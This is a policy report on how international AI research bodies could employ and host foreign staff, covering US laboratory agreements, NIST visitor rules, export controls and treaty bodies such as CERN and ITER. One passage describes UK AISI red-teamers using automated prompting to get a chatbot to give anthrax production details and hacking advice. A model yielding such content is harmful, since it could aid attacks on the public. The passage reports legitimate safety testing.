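# Institutional models for international AI research bodies that host foreign staff

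## What an international AI research body is and what hosting foreign staff involves

An international AI research body is a laboratory or institute in which several states take part by sending staff, providing funding, or helping to run it. Some of the proposed bodies would build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Others would only test such models for danger, and others would do both. The host country is the state where the staff and computers are located. Foreign staff are those who are not citizens of the host country, whoever pays them.

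Governments have so far promised to lend each other staff, a more modest step than creating a common laboratory. In September 2025 the United States and Britain signed a technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, in which they agreed to exchange talent between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), two government bodies that study advanced models. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) lists the exchange alongside joint work on measurement and standards.

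Suppose AISI sends one of its scientists to CAISI for a year to test an American model that its developer has not yet released. Before she can start, officials on both sides have to settle who employs her and who pays her salary. If she stays on the British payroll, she will have one manager in London and another in the United States. They may want different things from her, most obviously if she finds a dangerous flaw and her British manager wants to know about it. Funding also affects who pays her. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, New York Times reporting carried by The Indian Express, AISI has £360 million in government money, while CAISI will receive about $10 million this year. A host with CAISI's budget will probably expect visitors to arrive with their salaries already covered.

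She needs a visa that allows the work and must pass a security screening. American officials can take her British clearance into account, but they still decide whether to accept it or run their own checks. Ownership of the results also has to be settled. AISI normally reports the weaknesses it finds to the company concerned, publishes research, and works with Britain's security agencies. All of those parties and the American hosts would be interested in a visitor's findings, but a list of working attacks on an unreleased model can't be freely shared among them. The last question is how much of the model she may access, which requires defining some terms first.

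### Weights, compute and tests

Developers train a frontier model by running a very large quantity of data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can run the model. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, usually counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It depends on the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of times the developers reuse that data (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

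In their paper, they argue for governing AI through its hardware because chips are physical objects, so an owner can keep people away from them. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control once somebody has them. This matters for hosting foreign staff because a host can cancel a visitor's computer account in an afternoon but has no comparable way to recall model weights she has already copied.

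A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, and tests the safeguards its developer has put around it. The New York Times reporters watched one at AISI. Four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and eventually it listed the ingredients and equipment and gave a method. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

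An attack of this kind uses only questions and answers, so a tester can carry it out without the weights. A team that wants to inspect the model's internal workings, or to retrain it to see whether the safeguards can be removed, needs the weights or something close to them. Access can therefore range from an ordinary user's account, to a version with some safeguards switched off, to the weights themselves on a machine the tester controls. The two governments would have to choose a level of access for each visitor and probably for each model.

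A visiting researcher's nationality may determine whether she can use an American model before anyone considers her project. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. On June 12, 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models. Mondaq's legal commentary *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and it disabled the models for all users. In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, for Mythos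 5 but kept the restriction on Fable 5.

The legal basis for the licence requirement is uncertain. Export-control experts pointed out in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that companies mostly offer models by remote access, which the export regulations do not control. Still, in mid-June Anthropic would have needed a licence before letting a visiting British scientist test the model, even in an American office.

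### Three ways of joining

The scientist in this example is on secondment, a posting in which a person works for one organisation while another still employs her and usually pays her. Governments like secondments because the person brings home what she has learned about methods and the models. The host's security officers see secondments as a problem for the same reason.

Direct employment avoids the double loyalty, at least formally, because the body hires foreigners on its own contracts and they answer to it alone. AISI already does this. Xander Davies, an American computer scientist, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco and leads its red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems. Such hiring can bring in very good people, but it creates no tie between the two governments and gives the home country no claim to the employee's findings.

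Visiting access is the lightest arrangement. A researcher comes for a limited period or a particular task and receives a pass and a computer account, but does not join the host's staff. US government laboratories call such a person a guest researcher. A visitor more often brings her own project and does it under the host's rules, whereas a secondee normally does the host's work under the host's managers. Sometimes nobody needs to travel. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), Britain promised the Canadian institute a share of AISI's priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national computing facility, for their joint research.

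Ministers have repeatedly promised secondments. The American and British institutes, under their earlier names, announced "expert personnel exchanges" in 2024, in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Britain and Canada undertook that May to "facilitate professional exchanges and secondments". In May 2026 Britain and Australia signed a memorandum that will "open the door to staff exchanges", according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The governments did not specify a number of posts, a length of stay or a level of access to models in either the Canadian or the Australian announcement, so both are better evidence that they are willing to exchange staff than that they have done so.

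### Three legal forms

Most existing bodies are national laboratories that take foreign guests. The host state owns and funds the laboratory and writes its rules. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a British government department and describes itself as a kind of start-up within government, with leaders drawn from the intelligence agency GCHQ, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Foreigners work in these laboratories by permission of the host state. Their own governments may have signed a memorandum about the arrangement, but they have no vote on the budget or research programme and can do little more than complain if the host changes its mind.

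A state can also set up an institute under its own law and then invite other states to fund and govern it jointly. The most developed plan of this type for AI is Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022), which would put the institute at an American university. Partner governments contribute money or make in-kind contributions of people, equipment or data, such as a seconded scientist whose home institute still pays her. In return, they get a say in the agenda and security rules through an agreement they negotiate at the founding. The host country's visa rules, export controls and criminal law still apply.

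A treaty organisation is a body that states create by agreement. It has its own legal personality and staff rules, and certain immunities from the host country's law. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is a familiar example. Because the organisation is a legal person, it can hire staff itself, so a British scientist at CERN may be employed by CERN rather than by Britain or the host country. The host country owes its obligations to the other members under international law and cannot change them alone.

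The same way of joining can be used in more than one of these forms. A national laboratory can employ a foreigner outright, as AISI employs Davies, and a treaty organisation can take secondees and visitors alongside its own staff. The forms differ mainly in who has standing to object when the host country wants to shut somebody out. A guest's government can protest. A co-funder can also withhold its money or vote against the management, and a treaty member can claim a breach of law. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever physically controls chips can exclude others from using them, and this applies to a host country whether it is dealing with treaty partners or guests. A treaty would give the host more reason not to exclude others, but the host could still do so.

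### How the question arose

The present debate began in the United States with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory commission created by Congress. Its final report of March 2021 recommended a Multilateral AI Research Institute in the United States with key allies and partners. The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that pays for research, mostly at universities, to lead the work. It also made recommendations on talent exchanges and on links between American research institutes and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. The commissioners wanted to strengthen the United States as a hub for collaborative research on emerging technology among states that shared its democratic values, and control over a handful of very powerful models was not yet the main concern.

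Britain founded AISI in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up similar organisations. Governments now had institutes with the same job, so exchanging staff was an obvious thing to offer. Meanwhile, researchers had begun to write about building models jointly as well as testing them. Sastry and colleagues listed "a joint AI megaproject" among the ways policymakers could direct computing power, but noted that they disagreed among themselves about which of the listed options, if any, were desirable. Other proposals go much further, up to an international project with the sole right to build the most capable systems.

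Cost is part of the explanation. Frontier work now requires very large computing budgets and the skill to use them, and few countries have both. The other part is dependence, as Britain's experience in 2026 shows. In April AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. It had no legal power to demand any model and relied on voluntary agreements with the developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports a September letter in which AISI wrote that, as Anthropic had made clear, no organisation outside the United States had access to the newer Mythos 5.1. The same month Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews.

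Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he partly credited a summit with King Charles III, which had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

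Informal ties between allies repaired the breach in 17 days, so perhaps Britain needs nothing more elaborate. But an arrangement that one administration can suspend with a request, and that takes a minister's lobbying to restore, is a weak basis for a long research programme or for anybody's career. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access and do more in areas where it can lead, such as methods for verifying claims about AI systems. While that would shift the emphasis of a national institute, the proposals for an international body address the same weakness and would change who owns the laboratory, who governs it, or how the national institutes work together.

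Proposals for organizing international AI research fall into four main groups. The United States and its allies could jointly govern a research institute open to foreign scientists. Mid-sized economies (countries with AI talent and money but no developer to match those of the United States and China) could share a frontier laboratory of their own. A single joint project could hold the sole right to build the most capable systems. Or governments could link their national institutes instead of creating a common laboratory. Advocates and critics disagree on whether foreign staff can work on frontier models without leaks, whether a multinational body could reach the frontier in time, and whether its members could hold the host country to its promises.

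## How US government laboratories and research agreements admit foreign researchers

A foreign scientist who wants to work in a US government laboratory needs both an agreement covering the research and permission to enter the laboratory, and different officials usually handle the two. A laboratory can sign a contract with a foreign ministry and then turn away the scientist the ministry sends if she fails the security check. It can also clear her quickly but keep her waiting while lawyers argue over who will own her inventions.

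In 2022, Stanford HAI reviewed most of the agreements that American agencies use for joint work to find a legal basis for its proposed research institute. Its account of the contracts is still a good guide, but the security rules around them have since tightened, and some agencies are still rewriting their rules.

### Agreements that cover the research

A cooperative agreement is a federal award for work in which the agency expects to stay substantially involved, whereas with an ordinary grant it mostly leaves the recipient alone. The National Science Foundation (NSF) uses cooperative agreements to fund research centres at universities, including the National AI Research Institutes. It set up the first 18 institutes in 2020 and 2021 and gave each up to $4 million a year for five years, which is enough to fund a good university group but would cover little of the cost of training a frontier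 model.

NSF and the university sign the agreement. NSF provides money, reviews the centre every year and monitors whether it is meeting its commitments. It does not own the facilities, and it gives the centre wide freedom in hiring. A foreign organisation can take part by providing staff for particular projects, dealing mainly with the university. Most of the research is unclassified, so these visiting researchers need no US security clearance, though they may have to disclose their other jobs and funding. They can use whatever data, computers and models the university has. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the university can generally keep inventions it makes with federal money, subject to a free licence for the government. The share that goes to a visitor's home employer depends on its agreement with the university.

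Stanford HAI liked cooperative agreements because an agency can set one up quickly, without following the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. The agency can also end one fairly easily. Federal rules let it terminate an award that no longer serves its priorities, if the award's terms say so. The latest draft of NSF's award guide no longer lists "changes in priorities" as a ground for termination. But FASEB's *NSF GFA Revision Comments* (2026), a submission from a federation of biology societies, points out that NSF would still have the power to terminate awards for that reason. NSF could also still suspend an award immediately in "the government's interest", which the draft doesn't define. A foreign government with five scientists at such a centre would depend on an award it hadn't signed, and it couldn't defend that award if the agency decided to end it.

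A Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), which Congress created in 1986, is a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation, in this case a foreign government. The laboratory can contribute people, equipment and know-how, but the law forbids it to give money to a non-federal partner. The partner can contribute money, people or both. The arrangement suits a government that is willing to lend scientists without being paid for them. Stanford HAI lists visits, assignments and staff exchanges among the in-kind contributions that Energy Department laboratories can accept from foreign government bodies under a CRADA.

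Suppose a foreign institute offers a laboratory an evaluator whose salary, housing and travel cost the institute $200,000 a year. The two sides write a statement of the joint work, including her tasks, and record $400,000 over two years as the institute's contribution. The laboratory lists its staff time, computing and office space as its own contribution. Neither side has to pay the other. The institute keeps paying the evaluator, who works to the agreed plan and does not become a federal employee.

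The laboratory's director signs the agreement for the American side. The parent agency can reserve 30 days to reject or change the terms, and if a contractor runs the laboratory, the agency must first approve the work statement. If a foreign government controls the partner, the director must also consider whether that government lets American organisations make similar agreements. Each side normally keeps what its own people invent, with a licence for the US government, and the laboratory can license its inventions to the partner. The two sides can agree to keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. This provision may be the most useful for AI testing, since it could cover a list of working attacks on a model.

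A ministry with money but few staff might prefer a Strategic Partnership Project, a contract in which an outside sponsor pays an Energy Department laboratory to do a piece of work, normally at full cost. The work has to fit the laboratory's mission, and it mustn't compete unfairly with private firms or overload the laboratory. The sponsor can send its own people to take part. It can also negotiate for rights in the results, usually from a strong position because it paid for the work. The department's laboratories can also use an Agreement for Commercializing Technology, under which the contractor running the laboratory takes on more of the risk and can offer a client more flexible terms. Both arrangements would let a foreign government buy time on American machines and help from the people who run them, but neither would give it a say in the laboratory's future work.

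Binational foundations do offer that kind of say, but they have no laboratories of their own. The United States and one partner country create each foundation by international agreement and pay equal amounts into an endowment. A board with equal numbers of members from the two countries decides how to spend the interest, mainly on grants to teams with scientists from both. In 2022 the United States supported four of these foundations, three with Israel and one with India. A visiting scientist on a funded team still enters under the host laboratory's rules, and results generally belong to the grantees. The US-Israel industrial foundation, BIRD, collects repayments from companies that bring their products to market.

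The foundations are cheap to run. The US-Israel Binational Science Foundation spends 95% of its budget on research grants and has supported over 13,000 grantees since 1973. But neither government has added to its endowment since 1984, and the foundation calls the rising cost of research its greatest challenge. A fixed endowment would suit frontier AI even less, because one computing bill could use up many years of interest.

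### Permission to enter

Most Energy Department laboratories are Federally Funded Research and Development Centers, or FFRDCs. The government owns them and a university, non-profit or company runs them under contract. A department order governs foreign access at all of them. It distinguishes visits, which last up to 30 days, from assignments, which can last up to two years and are renewable. A laboratory employee acts as host and files a request listing the researcher's details, the dates, the buildings and the subject of the work. Specialists in security, counterintelligence and export control review the request before the researcher gets a badge. The approval covers only what the host has described, so the host must request approval again if, for example, a researcher who came to work on climate models wants to move to cyber evaluations.

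These laboratories also hold data that their government sponsor would not give an ordinary contractor. Stanford HAI warned that foreign researchers might not be able to use this data, and suggested sorting it into tiers for different groups of researchers. Two people on the same project could then have access to different data.

Some US laboratories exclude certain nationalities before any review begins. Since April 2025 Congress has barred citizens of China, Russia and certain other named countries from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. The ban, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, did not cover the Energy Department's open science laboratories. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Press NIST Over Reported Limits on Foreign Researchers*, Senator Tom Cotton sought a much broader ban, asking the energy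 secretary to keep China-born researchers out of the national laboratories. Read literally, his request would exclude even people who left China as babies and have been American citizens for decades.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, houses CAISI, the centre that tests AI models. NIST admits outsiders as "associates". A foreign guest signs a Foreign Guest Researcher Agreement, and NIST records her citizenship, date and place of birth, education, home employer and any sponsor. On a separate security form, she states whether she has held a US clearance, has worked at NIST before or is arriving directly from her home country.

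Someone other than NIST usually pays the guest. For many graduate students and postdocs, a partner university pays them from a NIST grant. The government normally owns its employees' inventions, but that rule does not apply to guests, so ownership of a guest's invention depends on the agreement and on the guest's contract with their home institution.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined this programme in *Strengthening Disclosure Requirements and Assessing Training Could Improve Research Security* (2023). NIST's researchers worked with about 2,500 American and foreign associates a year. GAO (2023) found that NIST asked foreign associates to disclose more than it asked of Americans, and had not checked whether its security training worked. It recommended that NIST fix both. NIST was less likely to notice an American with undeclared foreign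 funding, who is at least as serious a problem as a foreign associate who has declared such funding.

### Disclosure rules, export controls and barred partners

Much of this disclosure goes back to National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in the last week of his first term. It directs agencies to protect federally funded research from misappropriation while keeping it open to international collaboration. Researchers who seek federal money have to report foreign positions, outside support and participation in foreign talent programmes. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* recounts that the Biden administration kept the policy and told agencies how to carry it out. The memorandum mainly gives officials information, and each agency decides how to use it. It sets no quota for foreigners and no limit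 on how long they can stay.

Breaching export controls is an offence even if everyone involved has been open about it. Under the deemed-export rule, the Commerce Department bases a person's nationality on their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and does not count green-card holders as foreign. Whether a laboratory needs a licence to share technology with a foreign researcher depends on the technology, the researcher's country and employer, and how the researcher will use it.

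An exclusion for "fundamental research" exempts most university research from the rule. It covers technology that arises from basic or applied research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no secrecy restrictions, whether for national security or for a company's benefit. According to Mondaq, researchers can then work even with nationals of countries of concern. Most tests of unreleased models would not qualify, because the developer will want confidentiality and the testers will probably withhold their most dangerous findings. A visitor who could join an open AI project without a licence might therefore need one for a confidential evaluation at the same institution.

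No general licence requirement seems to apply to model weights at present. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. That May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It has since acted against particular models by letter, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026. The regulations do not cover weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. For other weights, a laboratory has to check whether the department has sent the developer a letter, and a new letter could arrive during a visitor's stay. Giving the visitor a copy of the weights is also legally riskier than letting her send questions to the model, because it is unclear whether the regulations cover remote access.

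NSF is adding a restriction based on researchers' employers rather than their nationality. In *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a letter of 8 July 2026, it announced that its funds could no longer pay for research with organisations on certain US government restricted-party lists, or with their employees. It also said that senior and key personnel could not hold a position with a listed organisation or take research money from one during the award. NSF previously allowed universities to manage such risks but now considers that insufficient.

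Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) explains that the lists come from the departments of War, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security, among others. The policy covers cooperative agreements as well as grants. The scientists and an authorised university official would have to certify compliance when they submit a proposal, and a false certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A Chinese citizen employed by an unlisted British university could pass this test, while a British citizen with a part-time post at a listed Chinese institute would not.

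NSF planned to apply the prohibition in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, but did not finish the rules by then. It received more than 3,000 comments on its first draft guide, published a revised one on 28 October and took comments until 27 November. FASEB welcomed the revision's limits on the ban, which applies only to organisations on named lists and still allows researchers to take part in open, reciprocal international exchanges. Other groups were less satisfied. In early December, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) described the new version as watered down but reported warnings that it could still discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. NSF's 2024 guide remains in force with supplements, because NSF deferred the 2026 edition while the White House budget office rewrote the rules for all federal grants.

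### The NIST limits of 2026

In January 2026, supervisors at NIST began telling researchers that foreign colleagues would soon have to leave after three years. A rule restricting after-hours access for all noncitizens had just taken effect. According to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Representatives press NIST for answers on limits to international researchers* (2026), sources at the institute thought the time limit took effect late that month. James Kushmerick, director of NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory, confirmed the limit at a staff meeting on 4 February, but staff had still seen nothing in writing.

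Boulder Reporting Lab, a news outlet in the Colorado city where NIST has one of its two main campuses, published the first detailed account on 12 February. Foreign graduate students and postdocs would receive two-year access agreements and could apply for one more year. NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve every agreement personally. Before taking on a foreign researcher, a laboratory leader would have to show that no qualified American was available. A government official estimated that NIST had about 500 international guest researchers, at least half of them probably students or postdocs.

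The limit may have been broader than that. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) described a three-year maximum for noncitizens in general, and NIST scientists understood it to include green-card holders, whom export law treats like Americans. Years already spent at NIST counted toward the limit. One doctoral student in her fourth year had already passed it when she heard of the rule, and scientists told reporters that a doctorate takes five to seven years. NIST's databases already listed new, earlier end dates for noncitizens' agreements, and some students and postdocs learned that their permission to work there would expire on 31 March.

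That was the deadline for reviewing people from "high-risk" countries, such as China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Reviews were due by the end of September for people from "medium-risk" countries and by the end of the year for those from "low-risk" countries, which included the G7 and the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Canadians and Britons would also have needed Burkhardt's approval.

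NIST gave its reasons on 17 February in a statement to journalists, which Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) published. The agency said it was still updating its criteria for safeguarding American science. It wanted the programme for foreign associates to serve its mission, add value and minimise "risk to the nation". It cited the 2021 presidential memorandum and its own research security framework, and said the programme was intended for short-term collaborations. Some foreign researchers had been there for ten years or more.

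Those documents support some of what NIST was doing, but not a general time limit. The framework's risk matrix, which NIST added in 2025, flags ties to universities and military bodies in countries such as China and Iran. That is a reason to review people with such ties, but no obvious reason to remove a Canadian student after three years or to consider her fourth year more dangerous than her first. A time limit also fits poorly with a better argument, which Representative Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, made at a House hearing. He said the United States risked "educating our competitors" by training scientists who then went home to China, but a time limit sends those scientists home.

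Scientists objected mainly to the waste. A senior NIST researcher told Physics Today that managers had advised bringing in an American, having the foreigner train him, and then getting rid of the foreigner. A graduate student said a noncitizen colleague had spent several years building an experiment that nobody else was ready to run. Weeks before the staff meeting, Kushmerick had told Congress that there weren't enough people, domestic or international, to fill the available jobs in quantum science. Researchers also resented the secrecy, which some thought was deliberate. One said of the policy, "If it's written down, then people can point to it".

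Two Democrats on the House science committee, Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney, wrote to Burkhardt on 19 February to complain of "secretive, slapdash policy changes" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They told him to stop until Congress could consider whether any change was needed, and said that the rumoured measures went far beyond what GAO had recommended in 2023. They also warned that uncertainty might lead visiting researchers to leave before anyone forced them out. They asked whether NIST had altered any CRADAs because of the policy, and whether a laboratory leader could appeal on a visitor's behalf. Burkhardt did not answer by their deadline of 25 February.

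NIST then retreated, at least in writing. On 6 March Burkhardt sent researchers their first written communication on the subject. "There is no explicit ban on foreign national research associates from any country," he wrote in the email, adding that there was no mandatory time limit either. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) reported that group leaders had told foreign staff to disregard the March deadline, and that NIST had stopped shortening agreements. But NIST had not restored the original dates to agreements it had already shortened, and Burkhardt said the agency was still reviewing its security protocols. Some researchers were leaving anyway. The chief executive of Icarus Quantum, a company that used NIST's facilities, said the company would move out of Colorado.

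As far as is publicly known, NIST never adopted the three-year limit as a formal rule, and it has not announced what replaced it. An unrelated NIST rule of April 2026, *Eliminating Regulations Establishing Fellowships in Laboratory Standardization and Testing for Foreign Citizens*, abolished an old fellowship scheme for citizens of other American republics. The decision now belongs to Arvind Raman, who became director on 30 June, according to NIST (2026). At his Senate hearing in March, Raman, an immigrant from India, said he was not aware of any such policy. He promised to seek the best talent with appropriate safeguards, but would not commit to letting the current foreign doctoral students finish.

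Neither NIST nor the press accounts said whether the limit would have applied to CAISI. *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a CAISI notice for a job testing American and foreign AI systems, shows that the centre recruits through NIST. Federal civil service jobs mostly go to US citizens, so a foreign government's evaluator would normally join CAISI as a NIST associate, the group whose access Burkhardt was reviewing. A limit on all noncitizen associates would therefore have covered the evaluator unless NIST made an exception, but a limit on students and postdocs would not have. With no formal limit in force, the evaluator would go through NIST's ordinary screening, though the rules could change during the appointment.

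### A Korean evaluator's two years

Suppose the South Korean government wants to lend one of its AI evaluators to the United States for two years, on his Korean salary, so that he can learn how Americans test models for dangerous cyber capabilities. He would probably travel on a J-1 exchange visa. According to Neely's *DHS Finalizes Rule Ending “Duration of Status” for International Students* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security has admitted J-1 visitors for a fixed period of up to four years since 15 September 2026. AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026) reports that labour and education groups have sued to stop the change, but a two-year posting fits within the new limit. His government can choose among three routes.

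| | NSF cooperative agreement | CRADA | NIST guest appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | An AI institute at a university | An Energy Department laboratory | CAISI |
| Who signs | NSF and the university; Seoul has a side agreement with the university | The laboratory and the Korean agency | The evaluator and NIST |
| Who screens him | The university, plus NSF's rules if he is key personnel | Department and laboratory security staff | NIST |
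| What he can use | The university's data, computers and models | What the work plan and his access approval both cover | What NIST and the model's developer allow |
| Who owns the results | Usually the university, subject to the side agreement | Each side keeps its own inventions, with licences | Depends on his agreement and his Korean contract |

The university would be the easiest host. If it already has an NSF award, it can invite him without a new federal contract, and he can publish with his American colleagues under the exclusion for fundamental research. If the university named him as key personnel, he would have to disclose his other positions and, once NSF's new rule takes effect, certify that none is with a listed organisation. The university can teach him testing methods on open and commercially available models, but it probably can't show him an unreleased one, which was the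 reason for sending him.

An Energy Department laboratory would take longer. The two sides would have to negotiate the work plan, put a value on his time and consider whether Korea offers American organisations similar access. Separately, his host would have to request a two-year assignment. In early 2025 the department put South Korea in the lowest tier of its list of sensitive countries, which leads to extra review but does not forbid cooperation. If Korea is still on the list when he applies, the laboratory will need to allow time for this review. In return, his government would get a CRADA, a contract that sets out his tasks and its rights in the results. He could also work with experts on some of the world's largest computers, though not with classified data. CRADAs usually let either side withdraw at short notice, so the contract may not guarantee the full two years.

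CAISI does the work that the researcher sent by the Korean government has come to learn. A guest appointment there needs the least paperwork between governments, but it also gives Seoul the fewest rights. He signs the agreement himself, and his access to each model depends on what the developer permits and whether the Commerce Department has restricted that model. Because the tests are confidential, he can't rely on the exclusion for fundamental research. Under the limits reported in February, a two-year stay would have been allowed, but any earlier years of study at NIST would have counted toward the limit. CAISI might also have had to show that no qualified American was available, a requirement that fits his case poorly because his main qualification is that the Korean government sent him.

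Korea could combine a CRADA with a guest agreement, since NIST can sign CRADAs as well. The CRADA would list the evaluator's time at CAISI as Korea's in-kind contribution, and he would sign the guest agreement on arrival. Korea would then have its own contract with NIST, which houses CAISI, and a claim to a share of the results. This is probably the best arrangement that existing US law offers for such a secondment. The evaluator's badge would still depend on NIST's director, who could refuse to renew it without breaching the contract, unless Korea had managed to negotiate a commitment to renew.

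## How treaty organisations employ and host staff from many countries

If the Korean evaluator took a job at a treaty organisation instead of going to NIST, the host country would already have promised to admit him as a member of the organisation's staff. Such promises normally appear in the founding treaty, which all the members sign, and in a separate host-state agreement between the organisation and the country where it has its offices.

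### What the treaties provide

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971) gives the laboratory legal personality, which lets it own equipment, sign contracts and hire staff. A council of member governments sets policy and appoints a Director-General. The Director-General and staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. Most international organisations have a similar clause, which is easier to enforce against an employee, who can be dismissed, than against a ministry that tries to influence her informally.

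CERN has agreements with both Switzerland and France because its site crosses their border. The Swiss agreement dates from 1955. Police need the Director-General's consent to enter the premises, and local courts generally can't hear cases against the organisation. Employees have immunity for what they say and do as part of their work, but not for car accidents. The immunity exists for CERN's benefit, and the Director-General is supposed to waive it if keeping it would obstruct justice and waiving it wouldn't harm CERN's interests. Employees can't sue CERN in a Swiss labour court, so they take disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva. That tribunal also hears cases from the fusion project ITER and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

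Members can also agree to leave part of the host's law in force. ITER, which is building an experimental reactor in southern France, must follow French rules on nuclear safety and licensing under its 2006 founding agreement. In 2022 the French regulator withheld consent for a stage of the reactor's assembly, which added to the project's long delays. A host country could ask for similar powers over an AI laboratory.

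An organisation in the United States might have less protection from lawsuits. A 1945 statute gives international organisations the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that this means the immunity foreign governments have now, which does not cover many commercial activities. A body that licensed a model to companies could therefore be sued in an American court unless its treaty gave it more immunity.

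CERN taxes its employees' salaries and keeps the money, and the member states exempt those salaries from national income tax. Otherwise the two host countries would collect tax on salaries that Germany, Italy and the other members had helped to pay. The exemption doesn't cover visiting scientists whose home universities pay them. The United States generally taxes its citizens even when they work for UN bodies, which then reimburse them for the tax.

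Staff and many visitors receive a special card from the host country's foreign ministry instead of an ordinary work permit. The card lasts only as long as the job. According to CERN's *Changes in institute affiliation*, a notice for visiting scientists, anyone whose contract ends must return their cards immediately, even if the printed expiry date is years away. CERN can ask the Swiss authorities for a two-month "courtesy period" for the person to settle their affairs. People from outside Europe then face strict conditions if they want to stay. Even ten years in Geneva on such a card doesn't qualify someone for Swiss citizenship, because applicants need an ordinary settlement permit. Foreign employees have much less to fear from the host's immigration officials than guests at NIST do, but they may have to leave the country when their job ends.

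### Four staffing systems

The duty to take no instructions is strongest when the organisation also chooses and pays the person. Many treaty organisations can't afford to do that for everyone they need. The last column of this table is a judgement based on who pays the person and where their next job is likely to be.

| Person | Who chooses | Who pays | Likely loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN employee | CERN | CERN | CERN |
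| CERN user | The home institute and the experiment | The home institute | The experiment and the home institute |
| ITER direct employee | ITER | ITER | ITER |
| ITER secondee | A member offers, ITER accepts | The member | Divided between the project and the member |
| IAEA cost-free expert | A government offers, the agency accepts | The government | Divided, especially on matters that affect the government |
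| European Commission national expert | The home employer puts the person forward, the Commission selects | The home employer, with an allowance from the Commission | The Commission's work for now, the home employer for a career |

CERN has a fairly small permanent staff. At the end of 2025, its budget paid for the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). It also had 1,235 fellows and graduates, mostly early in their careers, and 12,639 users, or almost five for every full-time post. Users are visiting scientists who work on an experiment while employed by a university or institute elsewhere. Employees mostly build and run the accelerators, while users design the detectors and analyse the data.

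CERN's employees and its users have different terms. A presentation for CERN's five-yearly pay review lists salaries for staff, stipends for graduates, and only subsistence allowances for "associated members", the category that includes users. CERN also recruits mainly from the countries that fund it. A graduate post in its personnel department, advertised in CERN's *HR Data Analyst* (2026), was open only to nationals of member and associate member states. Users can come from other countries, and American physicists are one of the largest groups at the laboratory although the United States is not a member. Hosting users is a cheap way to assemble thousands of specialists, and their loyalty to two institutions does little harm because the home institute and CERN both want the results published.

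ITER relies on its members (the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States) for both equipment and people. Members can send staff on secondment, which counts as an in-kind contribution, as does supplying equipment such as magnets. The Director-General manages secondees and direct employees together, and neither may take outside instructions. But the members make most of the reactor's parts at home, through agencies they set up for the purpose. Many of the engineers who matter most to ITER therefore don't work for it, and their managers answer to a national government.

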